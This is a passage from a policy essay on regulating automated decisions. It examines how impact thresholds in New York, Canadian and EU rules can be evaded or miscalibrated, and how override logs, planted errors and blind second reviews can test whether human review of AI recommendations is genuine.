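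The EU's data protection guidelines limit this tactic because they don't count token human involvement. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, accepts that a hiring process can fall outside its rules on automated decisions if a recruiter weighs the scores against CVs and other evidence. But she must do this for every candidate, not just those with high scores. If 1,000 people apply and she reads only the top 50 files, the software has rejected the other 950.

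Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision and the system only supplies a summary or a score. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer nominally approve the system's decisions. Departments must assess many more systems as a result, which is practical only because the directive imposes light requirements at its lower impact levels.

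### What happened in New York

Employers covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor each year to test their hiring software for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify job applicants. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition. An employer could also have been waiting for an auditor, sent its notices by email or put its audit where the students did not find it. Some may have broken the law unknowingly, or because they thought publishing was too risky. The paper calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that publish an audit, but cannot tell how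 many of the rest were required to.

Employers have an incentive not to publish bad audits. Fines run to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad audit could cost far more. Auditors compare the rates at which the software selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that US regulators commonly use as a warning sign. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The law does not prohibit a low ratio, so an employer gains little by publishing one.

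The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, whereas the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Because these were only potential breaches, the audit does not give a rate of non-compliance either, but it does show that the city missed problems another reviewer could see. The Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the city had particular trouble where employers disclosed nothing. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*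 indicates that the city has agreed to improve.

The same uncertainty can arise in government. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined Canada's first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems. Many do not help make decisions about anyone's rights or interests, so they fall outside the directive. If a listed system has no published impact assessment, a reader often can't tell whether the department was exempt or negligent.

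### Splitting one decision into several

Environmental law had this problem long before AI law did. Ireland required an environmental assessment for new peat extraction only on sites of 50 hectares or more. In 1999 the Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, partly because developers could avoid assessment by dividing their projects, and because many small sites together could do serious damage. No peat project in Ireland had been assessed, although extraction there had become industrial.

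Suppose the licensing agency requires an official's approval for any system that will judge more than 10,000 people a year and lets its screener decide the rest. A company has hiring software that will judge 60,000 people a year. It files eight applications, one for each region, each covering 7,500 people. The screener approves all eight, and no official sees any of them. If the software wrongly rejects 2% of candidates, it will wrongly reject 150 people a year under each licence and 1,200 in total. The company may not have intended to avoid review, because its eight regional offices could have applied separately.

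A company can also split a decision into stages and describe each as preparatory. For example, one program scores the candidates, a second picks the cut-off and a third sends the rejections. The SCHUFA ruling partly closes this gap, since a decisive score counts as a decision. Canada's directive covers a system that makes any one decision in a series.

### Harms that stay small

Some harms fall below an impact threshold even when no one has split up a decision to avoid it. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to roughly A$4,000 per person. If the department had required a human decision only for debts above A$10,000, the typical victim would not have received one.

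A threshold based on total harm would have caught Robodebt in its first weeks, but it can miss severe harm to a few people. A system that wrongly sends three people to prison in a year affects very few people compared with a welfare agency's system. A threshold therefore needs two limits, one on harm to any individual and one on total harm, and exceeding either should trigger it.

### Measures that age

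Legislators often cannot measure harm directly, so they use a substitute that is easy to count but can lose its connection with harm. The AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for general-purpose models. When the EU adopted this figure in 2024, it was close to outside researchers' estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek said the model used 37 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for each piece of text and had trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of these figures, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when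 it answers, and the count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict over time. In 1972 the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and it had still not raised the figure fifty years later. Inflation had made $10,000 worth about a seventh as much, so banks were reporting many ordinary transactions that would have fallen below the threshold in 1972.

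### Errors near the line

Even a well-chosen threshold sorts some cases wrongly, because organisations have to estimate impact in advance. Suppose an official reviews any system forecast to judge at least 10,000 people, and companies' forecasts are normally distributed around the true number with a standard deviation of 1,000. A system that will judge 15,000 people will almost always be reviewed, but one that will judge 10,500 has a 31% chance of a forecast below 10,000, and so of avoiding review. A company whose honest forecast is 10,200 can also easily find a reason to lower it.

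The agency could require sign-off for any forecast above 9,000, which would cut the chance that the system with 10,500 people avoids review to about 7%. But a system that will judge only 9,500 people would then go to an official 69% of the time instead of 31%. The margin lets the agency accept more unnecessary reviews in exchange for fewer missed ones, but it doesn't eliminate either error.

These errors do the most damage when duties change sharply at the threshold. In Canada, one or two points out of 169 can decide whether a system may act alone. The agency could make the change more gradual by requiring a short human check for applications that affect between 5,000 and 10,000 people and a full review for those that affect more.

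### Testing the repairs

The agency could add up all the people covered by one company's licences for the same purpose over twelve months. The first of the eight applications would still pass, but the second would bring the total to 15,000, so it would go to an official. At most 7,500 of the 60,000 people would then be covered without human approval.

It is hard to know which applications to count together. If the agency grouped them by company, the company could apply through eight subsidiaries. If it grouped them by underlying model, hundreds of unrelated products built on one popular model would count towards the same total, and officials would end up reviewing nearly everything. US banking law has a partial solution. Banks must add together a customer's cash transactions on the same day, and it is a crime to split transactions to avoid being reported. The agency could likewise make applicants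 declare related applications and revoke the licences of those who lie.

**Random review below the line.** Suppose 900 of the agency's 1,000 monthly applications fall below the threshold, including the eight from this company.

| Share of files reviewed | Files a month | Time at ten minutes each | Chance of picking at least one of the eight | Chance of exposing the split if officials recognise it half the time |
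|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 7.5 hours | 34% | 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 30 hours | 83% | 57% |

A small random sample is therefore weak protection against one clever applicant, but it is much better at finding common faults. If 5% of the applications below the line had a serious problem, a 5% sample would include about 27 of them a year. Even if officials recognised only half of those, the agency would learn that its threshold was too high. Without a sample, it would hear about the problem only from the people the systems had harmed.

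In New York, a second reviewer found 17 breaches where the first had found one, which suggests that a second review can matter a great deal. But having outside reviewers spend an hour classifying each of the agency's applications would take about six full-time staff. It would be cheaper to let companies classify their own applications and publish their reasons, with outside reviewers checking a random sample and every case near the threshold. The agency should choose and pay the reviewers so that companies cannot pick lenient ones.

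Outside reviewers also need to be asked to examine the right things. Canada requires an expert review for systems at Level II and above, and the National Research Council reviewed the visa system. It called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", but it looked mainly at how the department had built the model, not at what applicants experienced. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the latest amendments, extended the expert review to the impact assessment. The draft still required no expert review at Level I, so a department that wrongly placed its system at this lowest level would avoid the expert who might have noticed the mistake.

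**Periodic recalibration.** Canada's directive provides for a review every two years, and the 2025 amendments followed the fourth review. Regular reviews can adjust thresholds for inflation and better technology, but they also give companies repeated chances to lobby. Goodwin reports that Colorado replaced its law after concerns about overregulation, and European legislators postponed their high-risk duties days before they were due to begin. Both changes may have been sensible, but neither was based on evidence about how the thresholds worked, because the duties had never applied. The agency could adjust its money limits for inflation automatically and publish the results of its random reviews before changing anything else.

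### The case for crude thresholds

All these repairs take time, and some make the rules harder to understand. A plain limit of 10,000 people has advantages over a careful judgement of harm. A junior official can apply it in a minute, a company knows which side of the limit it will fall on before it builds anything, and a court can settle a dispute by counting. An authority enforcing a test such as "materially influence" has to find out how each employer's recruiters use a score.

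A crude limit is also harder to manipulate than a case-by-case calculation of costs and benefits, because an auditor can check how many people a system judged last year. And if a few very large systems cause most of the harm, a crude limit will catch most of it even though it classifies mid-sized systems poorly.

That argument is weakest where people can easily change the number the threshold is based on, as happened with the eight applications, and it does not address small but dangerous systems. A crude threshold works best if the authority can also act below it. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and a company above the line can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The licensing agency could similarly let its officials call in applications below the 10,000-person threshold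 for review. Companies would lose some certainty, but the agency could limit the loss by requiring officials to give written reasons and to act within, say, thirty days.

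## What override logs can and cannot show

An agency that requires officials to approve AI recommendations will eventually have to prove that the officials reviewed them. Its main evidence is likely to be an override log, which records when and why people accepted, changed or rejected automated outputs. An auditor can sometimes use such a log to prove that an official did not review a file, but it is much harder to prove that she did.

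### What a useful record contains

If the licensing agency logs only the screener's recommendation, an official's name and the word "approved", an auditor will learn very little. According to a Mondaq article on AI controls, such a record may not show what information the official had, whether she judged the case independently or why she agreed. A more useful log would contain seven items, each with a weakness.

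| Item | What an auditor can check with it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The output and the model version | What the screener recommended, and whether an update changed its behaviour | Says nothing about the review |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether she had the evidence she needed to disagree | She may not have read what was on the screen |
| Time taken | Whether she could have read the file | An open file may be an unread one |
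| The decision, with any edits | How often she departs from the recommendation | Trivial edits look like scrutiny |
| The reason | Whether she considered the right question | People fall back on stock phrases |
| The later outcome | Whether she was right | It may take years or never appear |
| Who could alter the record | Whether the other six items are reliable | The list may omit old administrator accounts |

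The time an official takes to decide is most informative at the extremes. An official who approved a 60-page application after 20 seconds cannot have read it, but one who took 20 minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

An AI agent that works in steps needs a longer record. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose recording the agent's objectives and permissions when it starts, then every approval, override and correction as it works. They illustrate this with an agent that answers customers' emails, but have not tested whether such records help anyone find mistakes.

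### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system has become risky or changed substantially, and monitor it after sale and in use. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. All three articles apply from late 2027, along with the Act's other duties for high-risk systems.

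None of these provisions mentions overrides. The Act expressly requires a record of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified the results, but the list of required items doesn't include what they decided. The legislators could have required a record of human review for hiring or credit too, but did not. One could argue that a rejected recommendation is still an event relevant to monitoring, because a run of rejections may be the first sign that a system is failing. However, an employer could probably comply with software that logs its own scores, while recruiters record their decisions in a separate program that the logging duty doesn't cover.

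Organisations would be unwise to rely on that gap, since they may still have to prove that they assigned oversight to competent people with authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart will not be enough. The evidence it lists is a named reviewer, her authority to decide, the trigger for her intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

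Some mistakes also take much longer than six months to surface. A court ruled against Robodebt about three years after Australia's welfare department automated it. Under a six-month minimum, the department could have deleted its records of the early decisions long before the ruling. The Act does require organisations to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, so six months is only the minimum.

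### One override rate, two explanations

Suppose the agency has tried two screeners on 1,000 applications each. Its officials overrode each screener 30 times, and never rejected a correct recommendation.

| | Screener A | Screener B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 (3%) | 200 (20%) |
| Officials' catch rate | 100% | 15% |
| Overrides | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 0 | 170 |

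A manager who looked only at the override rate could not tell an excellent arrangement from a dangerous one. In the notation of earlier sections,

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of wrongful rejections. The log supplies the override rate but none of the three quantities on the right. Setting a minimum override rate would not help, because an official could meet a 3% quota by rejecting 30 files at random. With Screener B, about 24 of those rejections would be mistakes.

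The agency needs to know how far its officials depend on the screener, meaning how often a different answer from the screener would have changed theirs. The log records only how often they agree with it.

To measure dependence, the agency could hide the recommendation on a random sample of files and compare it with the officials' answers afterwards. Suppose officials always judge correctly when they work unaided. They would agree with Screener A on 97% of files, whether or not they saw its recommendations. They would agree with Screener B on 80% of files without seeing its recommendations and 97% after seeing them. All of that 17-point gap would be mistakes the officials would not have made alone. Real officials also make mistakes unaided, so a gap can mean that the screener is correcting them. The agency has to find out who was right on the files where the answers differ.

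### What a bank would have to prove

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that banks prove that human approval of AI agents is real. Hsu is a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the head of the US regulator of national banks. The proposal sorts agents into tiers by how much they do alone. In one tier, a person approves every material action, and a bank that claims this tier would need evidence of six things:

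- how long approvals take
- how often reviewers edit what the agent proposes
- how often they reject it
- whether they can see what the action will affect and its consequences
- how good a sample of their reviews was
- whether they catch incorrect proposals that the bank has planted

If reviewers accept proposals by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would assign the agent to a more autonomous tier, however the bank has configured it. This rule is sensible because it bases the tier on what reviewers do. Hsu and colleagues also note that even an independent assessor would need the approval logs from the bank's actual use of the agent.

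The first three kinds of evidence cannot distinguish the two screeners, though. Officials who reviewed Screener A carefully would rarely have reason to edit or reject anything, and might work quickly because the files were in good order. The sampled reviews and planted errors would distinguish the screeners much better. Hsu and colleagues don't specify how much acceptance counts as reflexive, and their working draft describes a method without reporting results from banks.

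### Planted errors, second reviews and outcomes

The Claude Code study planted one dangerous command per tester, and an organisation can use the same method continuously. Airports already use similar software, which projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. The licensing agency could plant ten flawed applications a month, each with a wrong recommendation, and stop any approval from taking effect. Over a year, officials using Screener A would catch all 120, and officials using Screener B would catch about 18.

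The agency could then estimate the screener's real error rate. If officials never reject correct recommendations, the error rate is the override rate divided by the catch rate, which is 3% / 1.00 = 3% for Screener A and 3% / 0.15 = 20% for Screener B.

This works only if planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If officials caught 30% of the planted errors but 15% of the real ones, the agency would estimate Screener B's error rate at 10%, half the true figure. Designers can also plant only the kinds of mistakes they have thought of. Because people notice frequent errors more easily than rare ones, regular planting probably makes officials more alert. That is good for safety, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply if the planting stopped.

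A blind second review finds real errors. Another official judges a sample of accepted files without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's decision. If she judged perfectly, she would find no errors in 100 accepted files from Screener A and about 18 in 100 from Screener B. At ten minutes a file, each 100 files would take about 17 hours. Some disagreements will be differences of judgement, so a third person may have to settle them.

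*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a second review at UZ Leuven, a Belgian hospital, where pharmacists check doctors' overrides of warnings about very severe drug interactions. The medication-checking service that includes this task takes half a full-time post. The review is not blind, because the pharmacists assess the doctor's stated reason, and it covers only overrides. That suits a hospital concerned about doctors dismissing good warnings. The licensing agency has more reason to worry that its officials will accept bad recommendations, so it should mainly sample acceptances.

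Tracking outcomes is the most direct test, but it is slow and some outcomes are never known. If an official refuses a medical device, the agency may never learn whether it would have been safe, but if she overrides a refusal and the device injures someone, her mistake will be obvious. An agency that graded officials by known outcomes would notice wrongful approvals much more often than wrongful refusals, so officials would learn to refuse.

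Some lenders fill this gap by granting loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom they would normally reject. The licensing agency could do the same for low-risk software through small supervised trials. For dangerous systems, such as a device that might kill people, it would have to rely on planted errors and second reviews instead.

### How employers shape the record

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration decisions and enforcement action. According to an Information Commissioner's Office decision notice, the ministry said the wider programme saves staff time because they don't have to search for the next case to act on. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), the campaign group Privacy International's summary of its complaint to the regulator, reports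 that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

Both features would distort an override log. The extra work discourages rejections, so caseworkers would override less often than their doubts would justify. An auditor could read the reasons for rejections but would have nothing to compare them with. A caseworker who later doubted an acceptance might also find it too late to change, and the log would still count her as agreeing.

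Training materials that Privacy International obtained through freedom of information requests support its account of the design. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it asks what would stop officials under pressure from targets and backlogs from approving recommendations automatically. Its concern is a reasonable inference from the design, but not a measurement of how often officials approve bad recommendations.

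Override logs can be almost worthless when staff are given targets for agreeing with an algorithm. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length its algorithm predicted, and had disciplined or dismissed people who did not. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and did not determine coverage. If staff were working to such a target, their close agreement with the algorithm would reflect the target and would not show that the algorithm was accurate.

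An organisation may also record few errors because its staff have nowhere to report them. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (Information Commissioner's Office, 2026) describes a border watchlist system, not an AI tool, that the ministry introduced in October 2024. Staff could not correct records themselves and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. By March 2026, after the ministry had introduced a temporary reporting system, officers had raised more than 6,500 incidents and the ministry had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Before the reporting system existed, formal error reports would have made the watchlist look far more accurate than it was.

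### Reasons that explain nothing

Hospitals have collected override reasons on a very large scale. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and a doctor overrides a warning by prescribing the drug anyway. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two Saudi hospitals that used a fixed-rule alert system. Between June 2015 and December 2017, their doctors overrode 4.23 million alerts, 95.2% of the total.

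The software prompted doctors for a reason at each override. They chose "no overridden reason selected" in 37.7% of cases and "physician approved override", which only restates what happened, in 43.3%. They typed an explanation for about 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those explanations were meaningless text such as "CCCC".

Yet two pharmacists who examined 307 of the overrides judged 79.5% of them appropriate. Their sample included far more of the rare alerts than their share of the total, so the percentage is not an estimate for all 4.23 million overrides. Doctors had good reason to dismiss some common alerts. For instance, a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up a dose could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs.

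The override rate was a poor guide to which overrides were sound. Doctors overrode 94.7% of alerts about duplicate drugs, and the pharmacists agreed with 32 of the 37 overrides they checked. Doctors overrode 49.3% of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, but the pharmacists agreed with 16 of the 37 they checked.

Even when a doctor gives a sensible reason for an override, it may not match what the doctor then does. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 121 appropriate overrides for which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended. According to patients' records, this monitoring took place in only 35.5% of cases.

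Reasons can still be useful. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports 98 written comments from 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors explained that a patient could not tolerate the drug, that they disagreed with the advice, or that the alert disrupted their work. They may have been more willing to comment because there were far fewer alerts.

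A cluster of overrides can also help engineers find a fault in the software. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that fired by accident when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record. Dismissing that alert was the right response, so training would not have reduced the override rate.

### What the remedies cost

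The Home Office could require reasons for acceptances as well as rejections, but writing them takes time. An official at the licensing agency who spent 30 seconds explaining each of 970 acceptances would need about eight hours a month, and the hospital records suggest she would soon use a stock phrase. The agency could instead require her to give a reason, and cite the page she relied on, for a random tenth of all decisions. At two minutes each, 100 explanations would take just over three hours.

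Requiring more effort for one choice is sometimes justified, when that choice is much more dangerous than the other. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to get a password from a pharmacist before prescribing two drugs that should not normally be taken together. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, but only after the pharmacist had explained the danger. An auditor should not compare that rate with one from a hospital where doctors can dismiss a warning with a click.

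Auditors of large logs have to work from samples. Spending one minute on each of the 4.23 million overrides in Saudi Arabia would take one auditor about forty years of full-time work. The sample should include extra cases from rare but dangerous categories, as the pharmacists' did, because a random sample of 307 would probably have contained at most a few allergy alerts. The auditor must weight the results by how common each category is before estimating an overall error rate.

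Sampling records is of little use if someone can rewrite them first. The UK's Post Office scandal is an extreme example. Courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon. The Post Office had denied that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, but in 2019 the High Court found that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could.

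To make tampering easier to detect, an agency can attach a digital fingerprint to each entry, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Anyone who changes an old entry must then recalculate every later fingerprint. An administrator who controls the whole log could do that, so the agency should send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. This costs little and reveals no personal data, because nobody can read an application from its fingerprint. But the fingerprints protect only what officials entered, so the auditor cannot use them to detect a false reason or a decision that nobody logged.

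Detailed logs also create a privacy problem. A full copy of what a reviewer saw may contain health records or criminal convictions, and timestamps on each decision allow close surveillance of staff. Privacy International reports that the Home Office may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting the other personal data in a case. The licensing agency could store references to documents instead of copies, and remove names after the appeal period. This would make it harder to reopen an old case if a fault emerged years later, so the agency should keep full records for longer where a mistake could do lasting harm.

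Reviewers also need protection from how managers use the log. If managers punish officials for every missed error, officials will reject sound applications to be safe, and if managers punish overrides, officials will accept whatever the system recommends. American aviation has a partial answer. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, which gains information it would otherwise not receive.

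Planted errors are also too few to rank individuals fairly. If ten officials shared the agency's 120 planted applications, each would see 12 a year. An official who caught six might have a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. The agency should use the combined results to judge its workload, screens and training, and keep individual results away from the managers who decide on pay and dismissal. This would make it somewhat harder to identify a poor reviewer early, but the agency could still discipline an official who falsified a reason or approved applications she never opened.
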